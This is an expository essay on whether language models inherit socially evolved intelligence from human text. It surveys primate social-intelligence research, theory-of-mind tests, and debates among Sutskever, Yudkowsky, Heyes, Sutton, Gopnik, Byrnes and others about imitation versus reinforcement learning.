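# Whether language models inherit socially evolved intelligence from human text without competitive training

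## Text pretraining, social evolution and training by competition

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of mostly human writing. People wrote most of that text to or about one another. It includes novels, court transcripts, negotiations, gossip, propaganda, advice columns and decades of arguments on internet forums, and it contains more quarrels, bargains and lies than anyone could read in many lifetimes. But during pretraining the model has no rivals, nobody tries to cheat it, and it has nothing to lose. The question is whether it learns the social skill that the writers and their characters used, or only how such passages usually continue.

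Many biologists think that human intelligence evolved largely through life among other clever humans, as each tried to anticipate, win over or outwit the rest. Some AI researchers concluded that machines would need similar competition, and they trained programs against one another. But people whose intelligence had already evolved this way wrote the text that language models learn to predict, so the models may acquire that intelligence from the text without competing themselves.

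### The social origins of human intelligence

The social intelligence hypothesis is the view that the demands of group life, such as rivalry, alliance and deception, drove the evolution of primate and human intelligence. Its best-known early statement is *The social function of intellect*, by the psychologist Humphrey (1976). Laboratory tests had shown that apes can reason creatively, but Humphrey knew of no wild ape that had made full use of this ability on a practical problem. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains did little but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, which looks like invention, but when the primatologist Geza Teleki tried it, he could not work out beforehand which probe to choose or how to twist it. He had to learn by trial and error or, better, by copying an experienced chimpanzee. Since natural selection tends to remove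 abilities that use resources but bring no benefit, Humphrey looked for a use of creative reasoning that he and others had overlooked.

Humphrey argued that the hardest problems an animal faces come from others of its own kind. In his example, Robinson Crusoe alone on his island faces problems of technique, and a technique keeps working once he has learned it. The real difficulty begins when Man Friday arrives. Similarly, a chimpanzee dealing with another chimpanzee has to allow for the other changing its plans in response, which it doesn't have to do with a termite mound. Humphrey compared social life to chess, where a player has to look ahead through the several replies that each move allows. In social life, the player has to do this with evidence that is ambiguous and short-lived, and that changes partly because of the player's own moves.

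From this Humphrey derived a runaway process. An animal's opponents in the social game belong to its own breeding community. If outwitting them brings more offspring, then whatever heritable trait helps an individual to do so spreads, the average opponent becomes cleverer, and the pressure to be cleverer still returns. He called this a ratchet and likened it to a self-winding watch. It would stop, he thought, when settling social disputes took more time than the animals could afford. (In a postscript he acknowledged that Alison Jolly, writing on lemurs in 1966, had anticipated several of his points.)

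Humphrey remarked in passing that the best published work on social interaction was literature in the ordinary sense, and he placed Aesop and Dickens beside academic observers such as Erving Goffman. If he was right, libraries already hold much of what there is to know about social life, and machines that learn from text can draw on it. But he also held that nobody can play the game of plot and counter-plot on accumulated knowledge alone, any more than one can play chess that way. The two remarks support opposing views of what language models can learn from text, and much of the later argument falls between those views.

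Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten named the hypothesis Machiavellian intelligence in the title of a 1988 book. The name has misled people, because the hypothesis covers friendship, reconciliation and alliance as much as deceit, as Byrne (2018) explained in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*. Machiavelli himself advised his prince to be friendly, generous and cooperative as long as this served him. Deceit does occur among monkeys. For example, a youngster that sees an adult monopolising good food may scream, so that its higher-ranking mother runs over and drives the adult away, leaving the food to the youngster. Byrne doubts that most such tricks require any thought about what the mother believes. A good memory for who is related to whom and quick learning from lucky coincidences would be enough. The same doubt applies to language models, whose behaviour may look like insight into minds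 but have a simpler cause.

The early case for the hypothesis was largely anecdotal, but *The Social Brain Hypothesis* (Dunbar, 1998) made a quantitative one. The adult human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, so it must bring some benefit that outweighs the energy it uses. Dunbar compared monkeys and apes by their neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex (the part of the brain most associated with reasoning) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The ratio rose with the size of the social group but did not correlate with the share of fruit in the diet, the size of the home range or the difficulty of extracting food. The same relationship predicts a group size of about 150 for humans, which Dunbar matched to clans and similar groupings in small-scale societies. Neocortex size also correlated with the length of the juvenile period,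 but not with the length of gestation. Dunbar took this to mean that a large neocortex depends heavily on what the young animal learns from others between weaning and adulthood.

These are correlations, and *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) points out that causation could run the other way, since brains that grew for some other reason may have allowed larger groups. Ecological explanations have support too. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence for both ecological and social explanations. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) reports that across 79 species of octopus, squid and their relatives, larger brains were associated with habitat but not with sociality. The question about language models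 does not depend on this dispute, because people have elaborate social skills whatever caused their brains to grow.

The cultural intelligence hypothesis, which has a different emphasis within the social camp, matters more here. It holds that an early and specialised ability to learn from others sets humans apart and lets each child absorb what the group has already worked out. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same battery of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by about the same margin on all the tasks. Instead, on tasks about the physical world (space, quantity, causes), children and chimpanzees both succeeded on about 68% of trials and orangutans on 59%. On social tasks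 the children reached 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. The gap was widest when the experimenter demonstrated the solution to a problem, with children succeeding 86% of the time and the apes 10% or less. But 74% of chimpanzees managed to rake in a reward with a stick, compared with only 23% of children.

Herrmann and colleagues suggested that humans might instead be specialised in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's mental states, because the children also did better on several tasks about physical causes. Humans also designed and ran the tests, but the team found no sign that this explained the children's advantage on the social tasks.

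If Humphrey's ratchet is the essential source of intelligence, a learner that has never competed lacks it. If the essential source is access to accumulated culture, a network trained on a large part of the written record is well placed to become intelligent. Such a network is only loosely comparable to a child, though. The children in Herrmann's study already had social skills, which they used to learn from the culture by following a gaze or working out what an adult was trying to do. A language model starts with the written culture and must get any social skills from it.

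### Imitation, reward and self-play

Pretraining has a simple objective. Write a text as a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, and so on. At each position t the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens before it (x_<t), and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

−Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

summed over all positions. The loss is small where the network gave the actual next token a high probability and large where it did not. With natural logarithms, a token that the network rated at 90% adds about 0.1, and one that it rated at 1% adds about 4.6. Most of the reduction comes from grammar, vocabulary and common facts. Some of it should come from people. Suppose a character in a novel does not know that a letter is forged, and the next sentence reports what she does with it. A network that keeps track of what she knows can predict that sentence better than one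 that keeps track only of the letter.

The pretraining objective measures how well a network predicts text and takes no account of who won, so a lie that succeeded counts the same as one that failed. Pretraining is therefore a form of imitation learning, which means learning to reproduce the behaviour in recorded examples, whatever its results. The resulting network, called a base model, continues whatever document it is given, whether a swindler's letter or a judge's opinion. Developers then put it through post-training, which covers all later training, including instruction tuning on examples of helpful answers, training on human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning.

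In reinforcement learning, the model acts, something scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The objective is to maximise E[R], the expected reward R, averaged over the situations and actions that the model's own behaviour produces. Because the model generates its own data, a bluff that works becomes more frequent even if no one in the training text ever tried it. But Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, note that in a small and unchanging world such a learner usually settles on the same actions in the same states, produces nothing new, and stops improving.

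Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the learner's opponents or partners are copies or earlier versions of itself. The objective is still expected reward, E[R], but R now depends on an opponent that improves as the learner does, so behaviour that scored well earlier may lose later. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, two equal copies average a reward of zero however good both become, so researchers have to measure progress against a fixed opponent.

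A strong opponent usually does not teach a beginner more than a weaker one would, according to Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, because a beginner who plays only a grandmaster never wins and so never receives a reward to learn from. A learner that plays against its own earlier versions always meets an opponent "neither too strong nor too weak", as Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) write in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. The paper, from the AI company DeepMind, cites Humphrey's theory as a biological case of the same escalation. It calls this an autocurriculum, a sequence of ever new challenges that arises because the other agents are learning too.

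Reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check is a third route, besides human text and competition, and developers use it heavily. The model attempts a mathematics problem with a known answer, or writes code that must pass a set of tests, and receives a reward if the check succeeds. It has no rival and does not have to follow any human's solution, because the program checks only the result. If a model surpasses people at mathematics after such training, that is evidence against the idea that only competition can take a machine that far, but it does not show that text was enough.

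It is less clear how far the route extends to social skill. A program can record the price that a negotiator obtained, but verifying that the negotiator understood the other side is much harder. Someone also has to supply harder problems, whereas in self-play the difficulty rises by itself.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Much of the evidence about social skill in language models concerns one part of it, theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and to use that to predict or influence them. Leslie (1994) credits the term to the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who introduced it in 1978. The standard test is the false-belief task, which asks where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) contains the most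 famous version, adapted from an earlier puppet task to study autism.

Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back and wants her marble. Where will she look?

Sally will look in the basket, where she left the marble. To predict this, a child must understand that she wants the marble and believes it is still there. The test works only if that belief is false. If Anne hadn't moved the marble, a child could answer correctly just by knowing where it was, without thinking about Sally. Children generally answer correctly by about age four.

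The children in Herrmann's study were well below that age. Their theory-of-mind tasks tested simpler abilities, such as following a person's gaze or recognising what someone had tried and failed to do. "Theory of mind" thus covers several abilities that develop at different times, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Unlike a toddler, a language model may have memorised the answer to the Sally-Anne story, which has been in print for four decades.

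### Presence, origin and sufficiency

Arguments about socially evolved intelligence in language models often run together three claims that call for different evidence.

The most modest claim is that a model can predict what people will believe, want and do in situations unlike those in its training text. Behavioural tests can check this directly if the tester changes familiar stories enough to rule out recall. They provide little evidence about where the skill came from.

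Evidence that a language model has a social skill doesn't establish that pretraining supplied it. Most people use models that have also been through post-training, and a chatbot's tact might come from thousands of human raters who preferred tactful answers. The most direct check is to test the base model and then the same model after each later stage of training. This can still underestimate the base model, which may have a skill but show it poorly because it lacks practice at answering questions.

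The boldest claim is that pretraining on text is enough for a model to surpass people. But a model might absorb everything humans have written about bargaining, become as good as a very able negotiator, and have no way to improve further. Establishing the claim would require a model that outperforms the best people at some social task after training only on text. Success after self-play or reinforcement learning on checkable tasks would not support the claim.

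## The case that human text already carries social intelligence

The simplest argument that pretraining passes on social intelligence is that predicting text well enough should require some representation of what people believe and want, as in the example of the forged letter. A second argument draws on evidence from human children, who may learn to understand minds largely through language.

### The argument from prediction

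Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave the best-known version of this argument in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had suggested that next-token prediction could at most match human performance. Sutskever replied that predicting a token well means understanding the reality that produced it. For most text, much of that reality is people, whose behavior comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas. He held that a network could deduce all of these from the prediction task. He also said that if someone asks a good enough network what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do, it may be able to extrapolate from ordinary people to this imaginary one, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". This second claim is much bolder, since a model could know very well how ordinary people think and still predict poorly what someone far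 wiser would do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text, as OpenAI's GPT models are trained to do, can be harder than writing it. Anyone can multiply two primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a reader who sees only the product has to factorise it to know what comes next. Similarly, a writer can make a slip without any effort, but a predictor must know the writer well enough to foresee it. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who guesses the errors of the person she plays. Guessing them correctly doesn't make her as error-prone as that person. People also spend hours or days on some texts, such as a character's lie in a novel, while the network has only a fixed number of computing steps to predict each token.

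Yudkowsky concluded that GPTs are trained on a different and harder task than being a human, so it would be surprising if they ended up thinking the way humans do. This qualifies the idea that models inherit social intelligence from text, because a network might become very good at predicting jealousy or bluffing by a method that no human brain uses.

Several readers objected in the comments that the essay draws conclusions about the system from the difficulty of the task. The difficulty of a task determines what training would reward, but not what any actual network achieves, and predicting text well enough to pass for a typical person is clearly easier than predicting it almost perfectly. The objection does not refute the narrower claim that the prediction objective keeps rewarding improvement after a network reaches human ability, and one of the sharpest critics did not dispute that claim.

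Base models are also commonly described as simulators, a word that Yudkowsky rejects. On this account, the network is like the laws of physics, and the characters in its text are like objects that obey those laws. A character may want to win a negotiation, but the network writes both sides and will make that character lose as readily as win if the story points that way. Social skill then belongs to the characters and varies with them. Since human text contains many more clumsy bargainers than brilliant ones, a better predictor portrays both more accurately, but its average character becomes no shrewder. The model may therefore answer a single question as a mediocre character when a different prompt would have produced a perceptive one.

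### What a belief is worth to a predictor

A small calculation shows roughly how strongly pretraining pushes a network to keep track of beliefs. Suppose the training text includes many stories like the one about Sally and Anne. In 90% of them, the returning character searches where she believes the object is, and in the other 10% she searches the other place. The relevant token is the one that names the place.

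A network that tracks her belief does best by giving the believed place a probability of 0.9 and the other place 0.1. Its expected loss, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), is

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.325

A network that knows both places but ignores her belief gives each of them 0.5, and its expected loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Tracking the belief thus saves about 0.368 nats on each such token. (A network that gave 0.9 to the object's real location would do much worse than guessing, with an expected loss of about 2.08.)

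Such tokens are rare, however. If they make up one token in 100,000, tracking beliefs lowers the average loss by about 0.0000037 nats per token of text. A corpus of ten trillion tokens would still contain 100 million of these cases, and a network that tracks beliefs would predict nearly all of them better, so training does favour such a network. But the reduction in loss is small compared with the reduction from learning grammar and common facts.

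The loss depends only on the probabilities, so any simpler cue that leads to the same probabilities gives the same loss. In these stories, the place where the character believes the object to be is also the place the text mentions first. A network that always favours the first-mentioned place therefore also has an expected loss of 0.325, without representing anyone's belief.

The two methods make different predictions only when the stories vary. Suppose that in one story in twenty the character watches the move through a window, so she now believes the object is in the second place. She then goes to the first-mentioned place in 86% of all the stories, and a network that relies on the cue cannot get its loss below about 0.405 nats. Tracking her belief saves 0.080 nats over the cue, roughly a fifth of what it saved over guessing, so a network that has already found a good shortcut has much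 less to gain from understanding the story.

The best reply in defense of the prediction argument is that a character's belief affects far more than one token. It also affects what she tells her sister, whether she is surprised to find the basket empty, and whom she accuses. A single representation of what she believes could help predict all of these, whereas a rule about which place came first would not help with any of them. The more varied the text, the more separate shortcuts a network would need, and the greater the advantage of a general solution. Only experiments can settle whether real networks find that solution, since it depends on what they can represent and which solution training reaches first.

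### Learning about minds from other people

Herrmann and colleagues attribute children's lead over apes on social tasks to an early, specialised ability. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that children get much of that ability from their culture. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2019), she argues that the mental abilities humans inherit through their genes are very similar to a chimpanzee's, with modest adjustments. Humans are more tolerant of one another and enjoy company more, they attend to faces and voices from birth, and they have larger general capacities for learning and self-control. In her view, culture supplies the rest, including imitation, language and mindreading, which is her word for theory of mind. She argues that cultural evolution changes how people think as well as what they think about.

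Literacy is Heyes's model case. Writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too young for genetic evolution to have produced brain mechanisms for reading, yet literate people have such mechanisms. Teaching builds them in each child out of more general abilities. *The cultural evolution of mind reading* (Heyes and Frith, 2014) had already described understanding minds as a culturally inherited skill, like reading. Adults who are expert at it talk with children about what people think, want and misunderstand, and the children gradually become experts who pass it on. Heyes's evidence for this comes from twins, from conversations between parents and children, and from deaf signers in Nicaragua.

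If Heyes is right, a general-purpose learner can acquire an understanding of minds from other people, mostly through language. A language model is a general-purpose learner that receives a vast amount of language, so her theory offers something close to a precedent for learning social intelligence from text. The parallel is imperfect because Heyes holds that a mental mechanism develops through a long series of interactions, with demonstration, feedback and encouragement, rather than being copied from one person to another. A novel or a forum thread records such interactions but does not respond to its reader. Pretraining corrects the network at every token, but nobody chooses the correction to fit what the network has misunderstood, as a parent would when correcting a child.

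Some people who study humans also dispute Heyes's theory. Morin calls her view of the importance of explicit cultural training "rather extreme". The philosopher Pierre Jacob disputes the comparison with literacy in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, published on the website Cognition and Culture. Learning to read recycles brain resources that evolved for recognising objects and faces, and Jacob sees no equivalent evidence that mindreading recycles older resources. Heyes discusses experiments suggesting that apes and infants can anticipate false beliefs without any conversation about the mind, and she attributes this ability to different and perhaps simpler mechanisms.

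If the critics are right, children are born with more of the skill than Heyes allows, and a language model lacks that head start. The argument from prediction could still succeed, because a network might learn from text what children inherit, but there would be no human example to show that this can be done.

### Agüera y Arcas on language and prediction

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, combines the two arguments in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (Agüera y Arcas, 2022). He begins by arguing that a speaker in a conversation has to stay consistent, because the listener is forming a picture of the speaker and will notice a contradiction. The speaker therefore needs a model of the listener that includes the listener's model of the speaker, and so on without end.

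Agüera y Arcas tested whether LaMDA, a Google chatbot, could track what people believe and feel. In one test, Alice leaves her glasses in a drawer and goes out, and Bob hides them under a sofa cushion. Asked where Alice would look first, LaMDA correctly answered that she would look in the drawer. In a magazine essay, he describes a harder case, in which Mateo crushes a dandelion in his fist after an overture from Lucy, while a third child, Ramesh, is pleased. LaMDA described how Ramesh felt about Lucy learning what Mateo thought of her overture.

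These are single conversations that he picked out himself. He calls them anecdotal and adds that LaMDA's replies were sometimes nonsensical. LaMDA was also not a base model, since Google had trained it further on a few thousand turns of dialogue that human raters had labelled for qualities such as being sensible and specific. But LaMDA could have learned little about jealousy from those labels, so most of whatever it knew about jealousy probably came from pretraining.

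He explains this by suggesting that complex sequence learning may be the ability that makes the others possible, including dialogue, long-term planning and theory of mind. He cites Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind yet wrote at length about colour, in answer to the objection that a network has no experience of what it describes. Pink made her think of a baby's cheek, and lilac, her teacher's favourite colour, reminded her of faces she had loved. She had built these associations from other people's language, and he suggests that a model's associations with smells or islands are of the same sort. But unlike LaMDA, Keller could connect the words to things she had touched and smelled and to people she loved.

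His book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) sets the argument in evolutionary history. In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he approved a summary of it. According to the summary, living things survive by predicting their surroundings, and eventually they had to predict one another, which set off an "intelligence explosion" in primates and humans. People invented language to share their hidden mental states, and it became a compressed record of their mental worlds. Language models learn to predict that record and so, on this account, do fundamentally what brains do. He had not expected this. In 2015, when his team was working on next-word prediction for a phone keyboard, he knew of nobody who claimed such work would lead to general intelligence.

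### Social conduct as pattern completion

Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, lead author of the 2019 paper that made the case for autocurricula, later led a paper that gives imitation a much larger role. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) proposes to model people as if each had a language model in the brain. In this model, a person behaves as if asking three questions and acting on the answer to the last: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this?

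In their example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also recalls that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will more likely eat the banana. A memory that apples are forbidden has the same effect, but also applies in many other situations. Her action a is a sample from p(a | o, z), where p is her predictive network, o is what she observes and z is what she has in mind. The formula has no reward term. Alice's goals come from the role she takes herself to be playing, and they affect her behaviour as part of the context.

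According to the theory, people can manage most everyday conduct without reasoning about what others think that they think. A norm applies to everyone in a community, so a person can follow it, and notice when someone breaks it, without working out what any particular person is thinking. Leibo and colleagues expect effortful reasoning about other minds mainly in situations that are unfamiliar, complex and important enough to justify the effort. If so, a network that has absorbed how many kinds of people act in many kinds of situations already has most of what ordinary social life requires. The exceptions include the plotting and counter-plotting that Humphrey had in mind, so the theory gives more reason to expect everyday tact from a model than skill against a determined opponent.

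The paper defends the theory by its simplicity. It accepts that theories based on reward can fit all the same facts, and shows that its own theory can imitate any of them: if the context states that the goal of a game is to maximise some quantity, a sufficiently powerful p will continue with the move that does so. But a network that has only read about a game may be far from powerful enough to find that move. The theory also assumes a network that already has social common sense, so it cannot explain how a network gets it.

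The paper also gives a more concrete example, a cleaning robot. Safety researchers once worried about how to design a reward that would make a robot throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray phones, which probably belong to someone. A language model can already distinguish the two, and its user can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. Leibo and colleagues took this as a sign that powerful AI had come from imitating human language, not from reinforcement learning. Developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, but they usually apply it to models that have already learned such distinctions from text.

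### A contest that took place once

This view allows that competition mattered. Duéñez-Guzmán, Leibo and colleagues write that interactions among people drove human cultural evolution, which produced the data that today's models train on. The process had to happen once, on this view, but a learner with access to its results need not repeat it. A chess student can likewise learn an opening from a book without playing the thousands of games in which earlier players tested it.

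People who hold this view can still think that interaction has more to offer. Agüera y Arcas told the Poggio Lab that he now sees "social scaling", in which many AI agents work together as a larger intelligence, as one of the biggest opportunities in the field. The view also allows for social knowledge that people never wrote down explicitly. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones that nobody can put precisely into words, such as how close to stand to someone during a conversation. A network has to infer that distance from the many scenes in text where one character stands too close and another steps back.

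## The case that imitating text gives only shallow social skill

A language model can infer from fiction how close people stand when they talk, but it has never had anyone step back from it. Critics give different reasons why this matters. The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks a learner needs goals and has to experience the consequences of its actions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her co-authors think language models pass on what people have discovered without discovering anything themselves. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks human social life grows out of innate drives, which a model does not acquire by learning to predict text.

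### Learning without consequences

Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, argued in Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that a language model learns from examples of what a person did, with the implied advice to do the same. In his view, a reinforcement learner has a goal, so its actions can turn out well or badly, whereas nothing in pretraining makes one remark the right thing to say. He rejected Patel's suggestion that next-token prediction was the model's goal, because predicting tokens does not influence them.

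Sutton also denied that language models have a model of the world. In his view, they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and they do not change when something unexpected happens. Patel objected that anyone can ask a model how the user is likely to reply, and that a model working on a mathematics problem will often abandon a failing approach and start again. Sutton agreed that the model would answer the question well, but he did not accept the answer as a real prediction because the model would learn nothing if the user replied differently.

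His distinction between what people say and what happens is less sharp in social life than in physics, because much of what happens in a conversation is the other person's reply. Novels and transcripts contain both sides, so a base model learns to predict replies as well as remarks, and its errors during pretraining do change its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). But the replies it learns from were made to other people. Suppose teasing usually gets a laugh in recorded conversations because people mostly tease friends who will take it well. A model that has learned this pattern may expect a stranger to laugh too, unless the text also shows how people choose whom to tease. Someone who had teased a few strangers would have learned from their reactions that strangers are less likely to laugh.

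About a week after the interview, Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, replied that imitation is continuous with reinforcement learning. He describes it as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the model guesses a token and earns a reward according to how well it predicted. A short calculation shows how close the two methods are. Suppose the model picks a token at random according to its own probabilities, and receives a reward of 1 if it matches the recorded token x and 0 if it does not. Its expected reward is then p(x), the probability it gave to x. Reinforcement learning moves the weights in the direction that raises this fastest, which is the gradient

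∇p(x) = p(x) ∇log p(x)

Pretraining follows ∇log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to the right token. Reinforcement learning that rewards the model for guessing that token pushes the weights in the same direction, but its steps are on average only p(x) times as large, because the model has to guess the token, while in pretraining it is given the token. If the model gave the right token a probability of 1%, the average reinforcement step would be a hundredth of the size of the pretraining step.

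The match depends on the recorded text continuing the same way whatever the model guesses. In a negotiation, the model's words change what comes next, so Sutton's distinction holds there.

Patel also argues that imitation is a good starting point for reinforcement learning, using Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels. Coal and oil are not renewable, but Patel thinks people could not have got from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without them. Human text may likewise run out and still bring models to the point where they can learn from results. On olympiad problems, a network with random weights would be like the beginner who plays only a grandmaster. A pretrained model solves some of the problems, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. By 2025, models trained in this order had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

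Sutton had already said in the interview that mathematics is different, because working out the consequences of assumptions is a different task from learning how the world behaves. Social skill depends on the second task, since nobody can deduce what a customer will accept. Patel's examples, mathematics and programming, both have checkable answers. They show that a model trained on text can still learn from consequences later, but not that text alone gives it much social skill. Patel also concedes to Sutton that models do not learn on the job, that they need far more data than people do, and that training on outcomes yields roughly one bit of information per episode, even when the episode runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

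The writer Zvi Mowshowitz grants that a system that keeps learning from the world might be a better design, but he finds Sutton's denial that language models are intelligent or have goals absurd if those words have their usual meanings. He also sees a kind of essentialism in arguments that a model can never do one thing because it lacks another, especially when people keep making them after the model has done it. This is a fair objection to Sutton's verdict, but it does not answer his point about feedback.

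In 2025, Sutton refused to count pretraining as prior knowledge at all. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed, the co-founder of his new company, Oak Lab, was content with any amount of pretraining. Their narrower objection, which bears more directly on understanding other people, was that the weights stay fixed once people start using the model. They argue from the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains so many other minds. Every learner therefore works with a rough approximation and has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in. Sutton gave the interview itself as an example. He cared what the investors across from him were thinking, and he said that no one could produce synthetic data about that.

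A language model can form an impression of someone during a conversation, because its input includes everything said so far, and developers can store notes for next time. But if the model has a mistaken idea about people in general, that idea will persist through any number of conversations until someone retrains the model. Sutton's objection therefore applies more strongly to a model's skill with the same people over months than to its skill with someone it has just met.

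### Language models as cultural technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) classes language models with libraries, print, markets and bureaucracies, as means by which people use information that others have gathered. A library contains a great deal of knowledge about people but has no social skill. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is, on their account, dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers. An intelligent agent, by contrast, can perceive and act on a changing world, revise its beliefs as evidence comes in, and set itself new goals. A chatbot looks like such an agent, but in this it resembles the invented characters through which people have long passed on information, from Anansi to Peter Rabbit. Shalizi (2025), one of the co-authors, calls language models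 "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". *AI as Social Technology*, which he and Henry Farrell wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) make the psychological side of the argument in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. They distinguish transmission, which passes a belief or practice from one person to another whether or not it is correct, from truth-seeking, which tests beliefs against the world. They find nothing in the training of language models that serves truth-seeking.

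But they also write that transmission is crucial for learning a language and for social coordination. Much of social skill is convention. A polite way to decline an invitation is whatever a community accepts as polite, so a learner that copies the custom accurately gets it right. In a talk that DeLong (2026) reposted as *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi concluded that generative AI works by formula and that human culture is "also pretty formulaic". The objection therefore matters most where social life resembles research, as when a negotiator has to work out what a particular opponent wants from a few ambiguous remarks.

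Yiu and colleagues tested their distinction with problems about tools. In one, the participant has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot is the one that works. When asked which object goes best with a compass, GPT-4 chose the associated object 83% of the time, about as often as adults (85%). When asked to solve the problem, 30 adults chose the useful object 96% of the time and 42 children aged three to seven chose it 85% of the time. GPT-4 scored 76%, GPT-3.5 59%, and the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 only 9%.

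An earlier version of the paper, *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), describes a second experiment, with a machine that lights up when certain blocks or combinations of blocks are on it. Four-year-olds experimented freely and worked out which blocks mattered. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to several language models, which struggled to find the rule. The models could not choose their own trials, so the experiment tested only whether they could draw conclusions from evidence.

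These results are now out of date. *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) used 20 new tool problems, to prevent models from relying on memory, and made them harder by adding a second tempting but useless object. When GPT-4o had to name its choice immediately, it scored 12 to 14 percentage points below people. When the prompt told it to assess each object before choosing, it scored 85%, within a point of the human average. In a second experiment, GPT-4o scored 86% and people scored 88%. GPT-3.5 had rejected a swimming cap as a way to carry water because swimming caps keep water out, but GPT-4o answered that an upturned cap would keep water in. GPT-4o still did very poorly on one problem that 80% of people solved, cutting a cucumber into cubes with a ruler.

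Gjerde and colleagues also question how Yiu and colleagues interpret the original scores. The gap between adults and children was larger than the gap between children and GPT-4, yet nobody concluded that children cannot innovate. The newer results show that the 2023 scores were not a fixed limit for models built on imitation. They do not show that text supplied the ability, since GPT-4o had been through post-training and could also process images. Choosing a teapot from a list is also very different from reading an opponent, so neither set of scores is much direct evidence about social skill.

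Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not seek truth, though in March 2025 they judged every existing attempt to be very far from human abilities. They add that large models might reveal patterns in human culture that no individual could see. This is a large concession about social knowledge, because it means a model trained only to predict text could reveal something new about people, such as a regularity in how millions of them apologise.

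### Innate drives

Byrnes thinks that innate rewards underlie human sociality, just as they underlie eating. An animal eats when it is hungry because eating is then rewarding, even if it has never seen another animal eat. A child says "I'm hungry" when hungry, not just in situations where other people tend to say it. Text records the effects of social drives in great detail, but learning to predict that text does not give a network the drives themselves.

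Byrnes supports this with the case of deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language. When new schools brought them together, they created a sign language with its own grammar. Byrnes argues that a network that started from random weights and never received any human language could not do this by learning to predict. When someone suggested that GPT-4 could probably invent a language if asked, he replied that it had already trained on an enormous amount of human language.

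His opponent in that exchange suggested that babies may be born with something like pretraining. The genome might be unable to store a trained network, but it could specify rewards that lead each child to build one. This agrees with much of what Byrnes claims about where human abilities come from. A better reply is that a model does not have to invent what it can inherit. The Nicaraguan children showed that people can manage without a record of language, but their case doesn't show what a learner with that record will lack.

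Byrnes's argument applies most clearly to motivation. In Leibo and colleagues' theory of appropriateness, Alice eats the apple because her context includes the fact that she is hungry. A person gets that fact from the body, but a language model gets it from text that someone has typed. The model can write a lonely or proud character without needing company or status itself.

It is harder to show that a model's lack of human drives limits its social competence. A model needs information about humiliation to predict what a humiliated man will do next, and novels contain plenty of it. Byrnes himself mentions high-functioning sociopaths he has known who communicated as much as anyone, though he does so to argue that good communication does not make people kind. If people without normal concern for others can be socially skilled, at least that drive is not necessary for the skill. But these people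 have other human drives, and they grew up among people who responded to them.

Similar performance need not have similar causes. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, argue that any likeness between human language and a model's output is purely functional, because children learn through interaction and several senses, while models learn from vastly more text. This difference is a good reason not to treat a model as a theory of how children learn language, but it doesn't show that the model is less capable.

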